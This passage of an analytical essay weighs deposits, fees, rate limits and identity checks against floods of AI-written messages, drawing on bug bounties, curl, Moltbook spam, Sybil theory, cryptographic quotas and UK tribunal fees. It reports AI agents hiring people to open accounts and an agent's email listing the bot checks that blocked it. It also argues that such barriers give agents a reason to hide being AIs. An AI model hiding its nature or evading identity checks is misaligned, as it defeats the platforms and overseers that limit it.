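while cheating yields (θ − κ)*v* at once, plus whatever the new identity earns, less the cost of starting again. Take an agent handling $1,000 per period, with values that Gatta and colleagues use in their simulations: a 6% fee, 70% of the money open to theft, β of 0.9 and a locking cost of 3%. Without a stake, honesty is worth $600 and cheating $700. With a 30% stake, honesty is worth $510 and cheating $400. (These sums ignore the new identity, which has little business at first.)

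A higher stake can also increase the temptation to cheat. An honest agent pays to keep each extra dollar locked up in every period, at a total cost of *a*/(1 − β), whereas a cheat loses the dollar only once. If *a* is greater than 1 − β, the extra dollar costs an honest agent with enough business more than it costs a cheat. Suppose β is 0.95, the locking cost *a* is 7.5%, the fee is 10% and the share open to theft is 99%. Without a stake, honesty earns the agent $1,010 more than cheating. With a 30% stake, it earns only $860 more.

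The agent in that example remains honest. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputation changes slowly enough to ignore, raising the stake never makes an honest agent cheat as long as the locking cost stays below the fee. They leave the effect of larger stakes to future work. They also find that a higher stake never increases honest agents' effort and may reduce it, because winning more business means locking up more money.

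The cost of tying up money hardly matters for a deposit on a single message, since holding $10 for a week at 10% a year costs about two cents. It would matter more if an overseer required every agent to keep a large standing deposit in order to send any messages.

The model assumes that a cheat always loses the stake. With messages, a cheat loses it only if somebody recognises the cheating, which the agent is trying to prevent. One advantage of the model's stake over a flat $10 deposit is that it grows with the amount the agent could steal. An overseer could require larger stakes for messages about larger grants, although the student's question is worth $5 to the student whatever the size of the grant.

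### Deposits for bug reports

Researchers have tested stakes on AI agents in simulated inboxes. Outside those simulations, the closest thing to a trial of these ideas is in bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. AI made it easy to write a plausible report, but it can take an expert hours to work out that a report is wrong.

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, argued in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that a deposit of even $100 per report would probably make a big difference. A claim with a 1% chance of being right was seldom worth writing up by hand, but AI has made it worth a try. Cohen wanted programmes to refund anyone who had made an earnest mistake, and to switch to a plain fee if refunds led to too many arguments over what counted as earnest. He also warned that swindlers could set up fake programmes to collect the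 deposits, much as Levine had warned about email.

Sherlock, which runs bug bounties for cryptocurrency projects, requires a stake in most of its programmes. In *Bug Bounty Program on Sherlock*, Aave Labs proposed that anyone reporting a high or critical flaw in a new version of its Aave lending software should deposit $250 in a digital currency tied to the dollar. They would get the deposit back along with the reward if the report was valid, and otherwise forfeit it to offset the cost of checking. Reports of medium or low severity would need no deposit, but could not later be upgraded to a higher reward.

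The deposit deters only long shots. High-severity rewards started at $5,000, so a report with probability *q* of being valid was worth filing if

*q* × $5,000 > (1 − *q*) × $250,

which works out at just under 5%. For a critical flaw, with rewards starting at $25,000, the threshold was about 1%. A medium-severity report also paid $5,000 and required no deposit, so someone with a weak claim could file it there instead. *Aave Protocol Bug Bounty Programs Restructure*, a later proposal from Aave Labs, raised the minimum rewards to $10,000 for high severity and $100,000 for critical. With the same $250 deposit, even a 0.25% chance of finding a critical flaw would be worth a try.

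In *Best Web3 Bug Bounties for 2027* (2026), Sherlock advertises a 52% "hit rate on impactful submissions", which it attributes to the stake and to checks by its senior auditors. Sherlock is selling the service, and the figure doesn't show how much of the hit rate is due to the stake, the auditors or the kind of researcher who chooses Sherlock. Immunefi, the largest marketplace for such bounties, requires no stake, and neither does Coinbase's $5 million programme.

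Sherlock acts as a third party between the researcher and the client. Its auditors propose a verdict, and the client approves or challenges it. The client would save at least $5,000 by rejecting a valid high-severity report, so it has a much stronger reason to be unfair than an officer holding a student's $10. Under Sherlock's platform rules, both sides must follow a dispute process, and clients may not dismiss a report as already known without evidence that the flaw was public before the researcher reported it.

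Under Aave Labs' first proposal, Sherlock would earn 5% of each reward. On a $5,000 reward that is $250, the same as the forfeited deposit. If Sherlock receives the forfeited deposits, it would earn as much from rejecting such a report as from accepting it, and more from accepting one with a larger reward.

Cantina, a competing platform, is more forgiving. *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a refundable deposit, with $100 as an example. Researchers get it back if an honest report turns out to be invalid, but lose it for spam, for deliberately exaggerating a flaw, or for reports that are clearly low-effort or AI-generated. This protects researchers who make honest mistakes, but the judge has to assess effort and intent as well as whether the flaw exists. The rule against AI-generated reports may also become outdated, since good researchers now use AI too.

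Ethereum's own bounty programme charges a fee rather than a refundable stake. Its submission form includes a warning about a large increase in reports and requires a "burn transaction", which destroys the sender's payment even if the report is valid. As a result, nobody has to judge who deserves a refund, and there is no profit in rejecting a report.

Aave Labs proposed using Immunefi, Sherlock and Cantina side by side for six to 12 months, then comparing the share of valid reports, the amount of spam and the number of researchers who took part. This comparison would be useful evidence, but each platform would cover different software, so differences in the results might be unrelated to deposits.

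### What happened at curl

The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, chose to stop rewarding reports of flaws rather than charge people to submit them. Their bounty had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. For years, more than 15% of reports had been right, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop", meaning worthless machine-written text.

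Stenberg had tried milder measures first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he required people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat.

People kept suggesting a fee for submitting reports. Stenberg, who wrote the 2026 blog post *The pressure*, thought dropping the bounty was better, because international payments and disputed charges would create work and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, and the number of reports fell substantially within weeks.

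The theory predicts this when the sender's gain falls to zero, but the evidence is mixed. Curl moved its reports to a different website at the same time, which may have deterred some people. Other free-software projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had not seen a similar surge, so the money cannot have been the only cause.

Curl returned to its old reporting site in March, still without rewards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that the number of reports had doubled again but that the share of confirmed flaws was back to about 15% or 16%. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use, and most were long and detailed. The team was soon getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

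A stake would have been hard to set for these reports. If curl had copied Sherlock's terms and 16% of reports had been confirmed, reporters would have lost an average of $210 of each $250 deposit, with no reward to make up for it. Most would presumably have stopped reporting, including those who found real flaws. Under Cantina's terms, most would have got their money back, and the developers would still have had a report to check every day.

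Curl instead changed how it handled reports. Stenberg's blog explains that the developers took a break in the summer and that, since 26 October 2026, they have asked people to report minor flaws publicly and keep the private channel for serious ones. Other programmes have asked for more evidence. GitHub's *Raising the bar* urges researchers to include a working demonstration of the flaw and announces a change in how the company rewards low-risk findings. Demonstrations used to take real effort, but AI can write those too. A commenter on Cohen's post, who had seen judges go through hundreds of reports to find a few valid ones, said that AI-written demonstrations could be hard to follow and hard to disprove.

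## Can rate limits hold when agents can open new accounts?

Curl banned people who sent worthless bug reports, but the bans failed because those people could open new accounts. Rate limits have the same weakness because they apply to individual accounts, and one operator can have hundreds. How well a limit holds therefore depends largely on how much another account costs.

### How a limit works and where it sits

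Many online services enforce their limits with a token bucket. Each sender has an imaginary bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and gains *r* new ones a day until it is full. A token here is permission to send one message, and has nothing to do with iLands' currency. When the bucket is empty, the system refuses further messages or holds them until the next token arrives. A sender who starts with a full bucket can send at most

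*B* + *r* × *t*

messages in *t* days.

Suppose the foundation gives each sender a bucket that holds up to five tokens and gains one a day, and each message uses one token. The doctoral student can ask a question and send four follow-ups the same afternoon, but no account can send more than 35 messages in 30 days. A plain limit of five a day would allow 150, and would let someone send five messages just before midnight and five more just after.

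The company that runs the agents can apply the limit before any message is sent. It could notice that 40 of its agents are about to write to the same philosopher, but it has no control over agents that run elsewhere and may not want to restrict paying customers. A recipient can limit every sender, whatever software they use, but sees only their own inbox. Operators can also limit themselves by making all their agents share one message allowance. This would stop a program stuck in a loop from flooding somebody, but not an operator who intends to do so.

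The foundation could instead set one shared limit of 60 messages a day for all strangers. Opening more accounts would then add nothing to the officer's workload. But the flood would take most of the 60 places, so the student's message would be no more likely to get through than when staff picked 60 at random.

Limits can work well on people who are not trying to get round them. In April 2020, WhatsApp began limiting users to one chat at a time, instead of five, when they forwarded a message that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. The company reported that the number of these messages then fell by 70%, but this was in the early months of the pandemic, when people's habits were changing anyway.

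WhatsApp's limit applied to each message as well as each sender. The software counted how often people had forwarded a message, so switching to a second account did not reset the limit for that copy. An AI agent that writes new text for each recipient never forwards anything, so this kind of limit does not affect it.

### The price per message

If an identity costs *I* and can send *q* messages before somebody closes it, each message costs the operator

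*I* / *q*.

If an identity costs $1 and can send five messages a day for 30 days, its 150 messages cost about 0.7 cents each. An operator who wants to send 30,000 messages that month needs 200 identities, which cost $200.

The limit therefore acts as a small fee. At 0.7 cents a message, the agent seeking the $100,000 grant would gain by sending about 1,030 messages, which would take only seven identities. The fee is higher when the agent has less time. If the officer decides tomorrow, each identity can send only five messages, so each message costs 20 cents. The agent would then send about 690 messages from 138 accounts, for $138.

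A stricter limit raises the price per message, but never above *I*, because each identity can send at least one message. If an identity costs $1, no limit can match the effect of a $5 fee. New accounts also undermine a price that doubles with each message, because an agent could send three messages from each account and pay about 57 cents per message, including the cost of the account.

### Moltbook

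If an agent can open new accounts for free, it can also send more messages for free, whatever the limit on each account. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in late January 2026, began in roughly this position. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that only about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents. The site did not limit registrations, so anyone could have registered millions more.

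That is about 88 agents per owner, but the average is misleading. A Wiz researcher had registered about 500,000 of the accounts, according to The Daily Wire. In the data behind *MoltGraph* (2026), the founder's X account was linked to 2,328 agents, and no other X account was linked to more than four. *Form Without Function* (2026) counted about 121,000 agents that posted anything in the site's first 40 days, so most of the 1.5 million probably never posted.

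Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that just four accounts produced the worst flood. They wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of the total, nearly all on 5 February. The busiest account averaged around 32 comments a minute that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. However, their wording was more varied than usual, which could mean there were several operators. Their share of comments later fell to 0.5%. Li credits action by the platform, though a one-day burst might also have ended by itself.

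*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that Moltbook limited software to about 100 requests a minute during data collection from January to March. If the same cap had applied to comments, even the busiest of the four accounts would have stayed well below it. Under a cap of 50 comments a day per account, the operator would have needed about 2,400 accounts to post as much on 5 February. Without a limit on registrations, a simple program could have opened them.

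Some operators spread their messages over many names. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same message, part of a scheme for creating digital tokens, posted 2,411 times under 136 names. That is about 18 messages per name, few enough to stay under many daily limits.

In early February, Moltbook added a test that agents had to pass. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified two spam campaigns from just before the change, which totalled 7,179 posts and were probably run by one operator. In the 40 days that *Form Without Function* covers, most of them after the test was added, 10% of all posts were spam.

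A change to the agents' schedule had a clearer effect. Many Moltbook agents run on a "heartbeat", a timer that prompts them every few hours to check the site and perhaps post. In early March, a redesign of the heartbeat halved the number of daily posts. Like WhatsApp's limit, it seems to have worked because most owners kept the default settings.

### What identities cost

Most large platforms ask for a phone number and text it a code before they open an account. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks code prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buying one requires photo identification.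 WhatsApp was among the more expensive platforms, at $1.02.

When the Cambridge researchers tried to use codes to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If the first vendor charged 26 cents for every attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24.

On the other hand, one SIM card can verify several accounts on the same platform. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much this saves an attacker. If a card costs *K*, supports *m* accounts, and each account has other costs *c*, then an account costs

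*K*/*m* + *c*.

The estimate uses prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014, the last time anyone published a full matching set. A single verification code cost 14 cents, a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and supported at least five accounts, and other costs came to about half a cent per account. An account verified with its own code therefore cost 14.6 cents, while one of five accounts sharing a SIM card cost between 3.4 and 9 cents. Assuming one phone number per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

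Agents can also pay people to open accounts. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job offers on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. One poster offered $12 to $15 for each new Google account, with places for up to 100 people. Others offered $3 to $5 for signing up to a cryptocurrency exchange and passing its identity check, or $150 for a verified account on a financial platform.

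The payments listed in these 303 offers are roughly what posters hoped to pay, which may be less than people would accept. Few of the places had been filled. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the work and was never paid. Only 99 of the offers came through the channels meant for software, and a person could have used those too.

The table shows what these identities would cost per message under a limit of five messages a day.

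| Identity | Price | Per message, if closed after one day | Per message, if closed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code, UK average | $0.10 | 2 cents | 0.07 cents |
| Phone code, US average | $0.26 | 5 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Phone code for WhatsApp, world average | $1.02 | 20 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Phone code, Japan average | $4.93 | 99 cents | 3 cents |
| Google account opened by a hired person (offer) | $12–15 | $2.40–3.00 | 8–10 cents |

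How quickly somebody closes an abusive account matters as much as what the account cost. But closing it within a day requires recognising the abuse that quickly, which is hard if each account sends only five plausible messages.

Money may not be the main obstacle for an agent that obeys rules. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent. The sender said its operator had given it a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10, without forging documents or defeating identity checks. These claims are unverified. The sender wrote that identity checks had blocked it "zero times" in 20 hours because something else always stopped it first. It listed tests to keep out bots, sites that refused connections from data centres, and payment services that took days to release money. It also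 said one discussion site had deleted its post because its account was less than seven days old.

The agent also complained that sites treated it the same as bots that hid being AIs, even though it said in every post that it was one. If that is right, these barriers give agents a reason to hide that they are AIs, which makes it harder for an overseer to apply a separate limit to them.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

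A waiting period for new accounts is an example of what Friedman and Resnick (2001) call "paying dues" in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They modelled a large group whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. In each period a fraction α of the members leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up how a name has behaved, but not who is using it.

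If people have to keep their names, members can punish a cheat at the next meeting, and it pays to cooperate. If new names are free, a cheat can discard the old one and return as an apparent newcomer. Cheating then stops paying only if newcomers are treated worse than established members. In the arrangement Friedman and Resnick propose, newcomers cooperate while established members sometimes cheat them. This lowers the average gain per period from 1 to

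1 − α/(2 − α).

If 10% of members leave in each period, the group loses about 5% of what it could have gained. If 25% leave, it loses 14%.

Mistreating newcomers only when somebody has just cheated would spare few of them in a large group, where somebody is always cheating or making a mistake. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do appreciably better than making every newcomer accept poor treatment at first. If the group charges an entry fee instead, a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats will often exclude poorer people who would have behaved well.

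The foundation might impose dues by starting each new account with an empty bucket or putting it at the back of the queue. The student is nearly always a newcomer and would have to wait. But an operator can open 200 accounts a month early and leave them to age, which takes a program almost no effort.

An operator can also buy an account whose previous owner has already met the requirements for new accounts. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace, at asking prices that totalled $366.7 million. The average asking price was over $14,000, but that includes the account's followers, which someone writing to a grants officer does not need.

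### Telling accounts apart

An overseer might test whether two accounts belong to different people. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that such tests can achieve little unless a central authority vouches for identities. Without one, the overseer can confirm that two accounts are separate only by having them do something at the same time that a single operator could not, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same minute.

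Requiring each account to solve a computational puzzle fails if operators have unequal resources. If the puzzle is easy enough for a student's laptop, an operator with 100 times as much computing power can pass as 100 people. The overseer also has to test every account at the same time. Otherwise the operator can use the same computer to solve puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another.

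Existing members could vouch for new ones, but if a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an operator who gets three false accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that preventing duplicate identities without a central authority requires conditions that are unrealistic in a large system. The remedies below therefore all depend on some trusted body, and they differ in how much it has to know.

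### Limits per operator

The simplest remedy is to make all of an operator's agents share one rate limit. This requires knowing which agents belong to whom, and the companies that run agents are best placed to know because they usually bill somebody. But an operator can divide its agents among several companies, so the companies would have to compare customer lists or use a common register. The register would seriously harm privacy because it would show who was behind every agent, including agents that people use to report wrongdoing or ask about an illness.

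The limit also works only if identities are hard to duplicate. Moltbook linked agents to their owners' accounts on X, and verifying a fake X account costs an average of 10 cents. At that price, separate X accounts for all 136 names that posted the same message would have cost $13.60. Stronger checks cost more to evade, but they do not stop people from selling accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that advertises TikTok accounts as having already passed China's real-name check.

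A platform that knows only phone numbers can limit the accounts on each number. In Maleki and colleagues' example with a 42-cent SIM card, a limit of three accounts per number brings the card's cost to 14 cents an account, the same as a single code, so sharing a card among accounts no longer saves money. People with one account pay nothing extra, though a family that shares a phone might reach the limit. Raising the price of a code by a cent in this example would have charged honest users more without affecting the attacker, who buys cards instead of codes.

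Loosening such a limit can make an attack much cheaper. Tor, a volunteer network for anonymous browsing, allowed two relay servers per internet address until 2023, then raised the limit to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that the increase cut the cost of controlling a quarter of one group of relays by between 8% and 72%, depending on how expensive addresses are compared with running a relay.

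### Proof of being a distinct person

An overseer who wants to limit each person does not need to know anyone's name, only that no two accounts belong to the same person. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to establish this in 2001, using a technique called a blind signature. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The student writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
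2. An issuer checks that she has not asked for a pseudonym before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet inside.
3. She opens the envelope and shows overseers the signed sheet.

Overseers can see that the issuer approved the pseudonym, but the issuer never learns what it is. In practice, software does this with encryption. The student should wait a while before using the pseudonym, because an issuer that watched for new names could otherwise guess which one was hers. She could have a different pseudonym for each community, so that nobody could connect what she wrote across them.

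*Personhood credentials* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI agents. A credential could show that an agent has a real person behind it and link several agents to the same person without revealing who that is. An overseer could then make those agents share one rate limit without a public register of operators.

A credential scheme needs an issuer that checks everyone once and that overseers trust not to issue credentials to people who don't exist. The issuer still knows who has a credential, even if it doesn't know how they use it. People can also rent out their credentials. If 200 people each rented theirs out for $5 a month, the operator could send its 30,000 messages for $1,000, or about 3 cents each.

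That is five times what $1 accounts would cost, and the operator has to find 200 willing people. The supply is also limited, because a person whose credential has been banned cannot get another. People who need theirs for other things would therefore probably want much more than $5.

Scarce identities also allow a much stricter limit. The foundation could accept three first-contact messages per person per month, enough for the student's question and two follow-ups. At $5 per credential, each message would cost the operator $1.67. The agent seeking the grant would still gain from sending about 480 messages, but it would need to recruit 160 people to send them.

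### Quotas that expose those who exceed them

If a credential uses one lasting pseudonym, an overseer can link all the messages the student has sent it. A cryptographic quota can hide the link between her messages as long as she stays within the limit. One such design, the rate-limiting nullifier, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Each member of the system has a secret number *s*. For each day, the member's software uses *s* to work out another number, *a*, which gives the line

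*y* = *s* + *a* × *x*.

Every message must include one point on the day's line. The software calculates *x* from the text of the message and attaches a proof that the point is correct and that the sender is a member, without revealing which member. One point doesn't reveal *s*, because many lines pass through it. But a member who sends two messages on the same day reveals two points, and anyone who has both can work out *s*.

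For example, let *s* be 7 and *a* be 3. A message with *x* = 2 carries *y* = 13, and one with *x* = 5 carries *y* = 22. The slope is (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, so *s* is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers, and can allow five messages a day by giving each member five lines. Once the secret is known, the system can expel the member or take their deposit.

This works like a stake, except that nobody has to judge whether the member broke the rule, since that can be calculated. It needs a list of members and a shared record of the points, so that a member cannot exceed the quota by writing to two different servers. The loss of privacy falls mainly on people who exceed the quota, but some of them will exceed it by accident, for instance because their phone and laptop each sent a message without sharing a count.

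A quota does not stop an operator who holds many memberships and stays within the limit on each. Suppose membership requires a $100 deposit, refunded when the member leaves. An operator with 200 memberships ties up $20,000. At 10% a year, that costs about $167 a month, or 0.6 cents per message if the operator sends 30,000 messages a month. This is slightly cheaper than buying 200 accounts at $1 each, so the system also has to ensure that each person can join only once.

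Lending a membership is riskier than lending an ordinary account, because a borrower who knows the secret can exceed the quota and cost the lender the deposit. The lender can avoid this by keeping the secret and sending the operator's messages personally, for payment. Some of the offers that Mehta and Deshkumar studied already worked this way. One was for up to 500 people to follow a social media account for $1 each. If people would send messages to a grants officer on the same terms, every message would come from a different real person, and no proof of personhood would detect the campaign.

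## Which legitimate speakers do charges silence?

The daily email limits that Laurie and Clayton considered would have restricted a small share of people, all of them heavy senders. A fee high enough to deter an agent seeking a grant would instead affect people who write once and gain little or nothing from doing so.

### Private gain and public value

Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, describes how a submission fee at an academic journal lets through the authors who most value an attempt at publication. They may value it because they are ambitious, rich or overconfident, or because their paper is good. The fee improves the submissions a journal receives only if authors who value the attempt more also have better papers on average.

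A nurse might write to the foundation to warn that a clinic it funds keeps vaccines in a broken refrigerator. Suppose one such warning in ten is correct, and acting on a correct one prevents $50,000 of harm. Reading each warning is then worth $5,000 on average to the foundation and the clinic's patients, while the nurse gains nothing and may get into trouble at work.

| Sender | Sender's gain from the first message | Average value to the foundation and those it serves |
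|---|---|---|
| Agent seeking the $100,000 grant | $200 | Perhaps nothing |
| Student with a question | $5 | A few dollars |
| Nurse with a warning | $0 | $5,000 |

A fee deters the senders at the bottom of the table first. Some nurses would pay a dollar or even $20 out of conscience, but the foundation would be charging them for doing it a favour.

A refundable deposit is easier on the nurse only if the officer also returns it for honest mistakes. If the officer keeps the deposit whenever a warning proves wrong, a $10 deposit costs people in the nurse's position $9 on average. Deposits on unpaid bug reports have the same flaw. The foundation could reward correct warnings, but rewards also attract people whose warnings are unlikely to be correct.

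An AI agent can be in the nurse's position too. An agent that checks a clinic's invoices might notice that nobody has paid for the refrigerator's repair. Its operator would have to pay the fee for a warning, but the operator gains nothing from the warning and in this case would rather nobody sent it. Agents with their own budgets may have little to spend. A $1 fee would take money that could fund the average iLands agent's activity for more than four days.

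### What effort told employers

Before AI could write letters, writing a careful one took time. The effort discouraged people from writing, but it also gave readers information about the sender. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much employers learned from that effort and what happened when AI removed it.

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects. Each applicant submits a price and a brief written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They split the data into the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

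A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had read the job description and responded to it. Proposals that a worker had largely copied from an earlier application got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In that earlier period, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices averaged $149. The same worker scored higher after spending longer on a proposal, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to complete the job successfully, so employers had good reason to care about the score.

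By spring 2024, the same difference in score was worth only about $15 to employers and no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the higher-scoring ones had taken less time to write. The average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and the average number of applications per job from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which employers could learn nothing about workers' ability from their proposals. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on proposals.

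Employers, however, gained very slightly, because lower wages outweighed the loss from hiring less able people. They did lose information about workers' ability, which ratings and other visible facts could not replace, since these explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The simulation probably overstates the change so far, because real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024. It also infers ability from the workers' behaviour instead of testing it.

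A charge of a dollar per application would probably have reduced the number of applications, but it would not have restored this information. It might even have deterred the more able workers, who tended to need higher pay on Freelancer.com. When employers cannot recognise ability, the workers who ask for the least pay have the best chance of being hired, and so the most reason to pay the charge.

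### When a cost is informative

Galdin and Silbert build on a theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. Suppose being taken seriously is worth *B* to any sender, and a convincing letter costs a good sender *c*<sub>G</sub> and a bad one *c*<sub>B</sub>. Only the good sender writes if

*c*<sub>G</sub> < *B* < *c*<sub>B</sub>.

For example, let *B* be $10. A qualified applicant can write a convincing letter in 15 minutes, or $5 of time, but an unqualified one needs 45 minutes, or $15. Only the qualified applicant writes, so the letter is informative. If AI then writes either letter for 10 cents, both apply. Both still apply with a $5 fee, and neither does with a $10 fee. No fee in between separates them, because it adds the same amount to both applicants' costs.

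A flat fee can separate good senders from bad ones only when the good ones have more to gain. A seller whose product works may have more to gain, since satisfied customers come back, but the nurse does not.

The nurse, standing next to the refrigerator, can easily give its location and read the thermometer, whereas someone inventing the story has to make up details that the clinic would confirm by phone. Asking for evidence therefore meets the cost condition better than asking for money, though it still takes some of the nurse's time and the officer has to call the clinic.

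Effort is also an unfair test for some people. Writing well takes longer in a second language, and AI can help people whose poor English would otherwise hide a good case. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) cites an experiment in which older, non-generative writing assistance led to more hiring without evidence that employers were less satisfied.

### How the price of AI changes the signal

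Vaccari's paper is a theoretical model of how the price of AI help affects what a reader can learn. Strong and weak senders produce writing of varying quality, and each wants the reader to think they are strong. They can write without AI or pay a membership fee and a charge per unit of use for AI help. The reader sees the writing but not how the sender produced it.

Suppose each point of quality costs a weak sender $10 of effort by hand and a strong one $8. Membership costs $4 and AI use costs $1 a point. Editing the output takes another $1 of effort a point from the weak sender and 50 cents from the strong one. (These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.)

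| Quality | Weak sender's cheapest cost | Strong sender's cheapest cost | Strong sender's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.6 | $5.20 | $4.80 | $0.40 |
| 1 | $6.00 | $5.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $8.00 | $7.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $8.50 | $1.50 |

The advantage shrinks just above 0.5 because the weak sender saves more by using AI and starts using it sooner. In that range, slightly better writing is poor evidence of a stronger sender.

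If being thought strong instead of weak is worth $10, a strong sender must produce something that would cost a weak one at least $10 to imitate. Without AI, quality 1 is enough and costs the strong sender $8. AI makes writing cheaper, but the strong sender then needs quality 3, which costs $8.50, so proving one's ability becomes more expensive.

The strong sender may then stop trying to stand out. If four senders in five are strong and every sender, strong or weak, submits quality 0.5, the reader treats each as average, which is worth $8 to the sender. To earn more, a strong sender would have to go beyond quality 2, which would cost at least $3 more and bring in only $2 more. Both kinds of sender therefore keep submitting the same quality, and the reader can't tell them apart.

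Whether the quality of a message tells readers anything about its sender depends on how AI is priced. If using AI cost more than $7 per point of quality, better writing would always cost the weak sender more than the strong one, and quality would again be informative. Competition can also solve the problem. When several companies sell the same tool, competition removes the membership fee and pushes the usage price down to the cost of computing. If that cost is $1, strong senders can again distinguish themselves, but only by producing quality 5.

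Both kinds of sender in the model gain the same $10 from being believed. The nurse gains nothing, so no price for AI would give the nurse a reason to produce expensive proof. Vaccari also considers evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. Enough of this evidence reveals every sender's ability, but the overseer has to supervise the trials. More capacity for trials can leave the reader less informed, because it changes which customers the AI company serves.

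### Employment tribunal fees

The British government inadvertently ran a large trial of charging people to be heard when it introduced employment tribunal fees in July 2013. Employees in England, Wales and Scotland, who had been able to bring claims against their employers for free, now had to pay. The fees came to £390 for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for most others, including unfair dismissal and discrimination. The government wanted users to cover part of the tribunals' cost, and it hoped to deter weak claims and encourage early settlement.

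In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ended employment tribunal fees in *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)*, a challenge brought by the trade union UNISON. By then claims had fallen by between 66% and 70%. The government's review estimated that an improving economy would have reduced claims from individuals by only about 8%.

The fees plainly failed to filter claims by merit, since weak claims did not fall more than strong ones. A consistently smaller share of claims succeeded after the fees came in, and the government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. The fees did not necessarily make the average claim weaker, because changes in which disputes settled early may have affected the success rate.

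Judges who gave evidence to the review said that the number of small claims, and of claims for something other than money, such as rest breaks, fell more than the number of large ones. In 2012–13, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards of less than £3,000. Three years later only 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760.

The theory predicts this when the fee is large compared with the gain. The median award for unpaid wages was £900. Winners could usually reclaim the fee from their employer, but a government study found that only 49% of winners were paid in full, even after taking enforcement action. If we ignore part payments, a worker owed £900 would have needed more than a 62% chance of winning to justify a £390 fee.

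The UK Supreme Court held that fees must be affordable in practice, without requiring households on low or middle incomes to give up an acceptable standard of living. Even an affordable fee can deny access to justice if it makes a claim pointless, as it would for someone seeking a small sum or no money. The court also found that the government had not shown that its aims required fees this intrusive.

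The Court rejected the assumption that a claim benefits only the person who brings it. One worker's case can settle the law for thousands of others, and employers respect workers' rights partly because they know somebody might sue. The nurse's warning likewise benefits people who had no part in sending it.

The figures are better evidence about legitimate human senders, who would have to pay the same fee as AI agents, than about the agents themselves. They don't show how an agent would respond to a fee, because the claimants were people who paid hundreds of pounds and usually had one dispute each. An agent can calculate its expected gain with less emotion, and its operator can spread the cost over many attempts. A tribunal also has to decide every claim it accepts, whereas a grants officer can ignore a message.

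### Fees for information and for submitting papers

From 2003 to 2014, Ireland charged €15 for a freedom of information request, unless people were asking for records about themselves. The country's Information Commissioner reported in 2004 that requests for non-personal records had fallen by about three-quarters. The law that introduced the fee also narrowed access to some government records, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. Nobody was using AI agents to send requests at the time. Journalists and campaigners often ask for records that mainly benefit other people.

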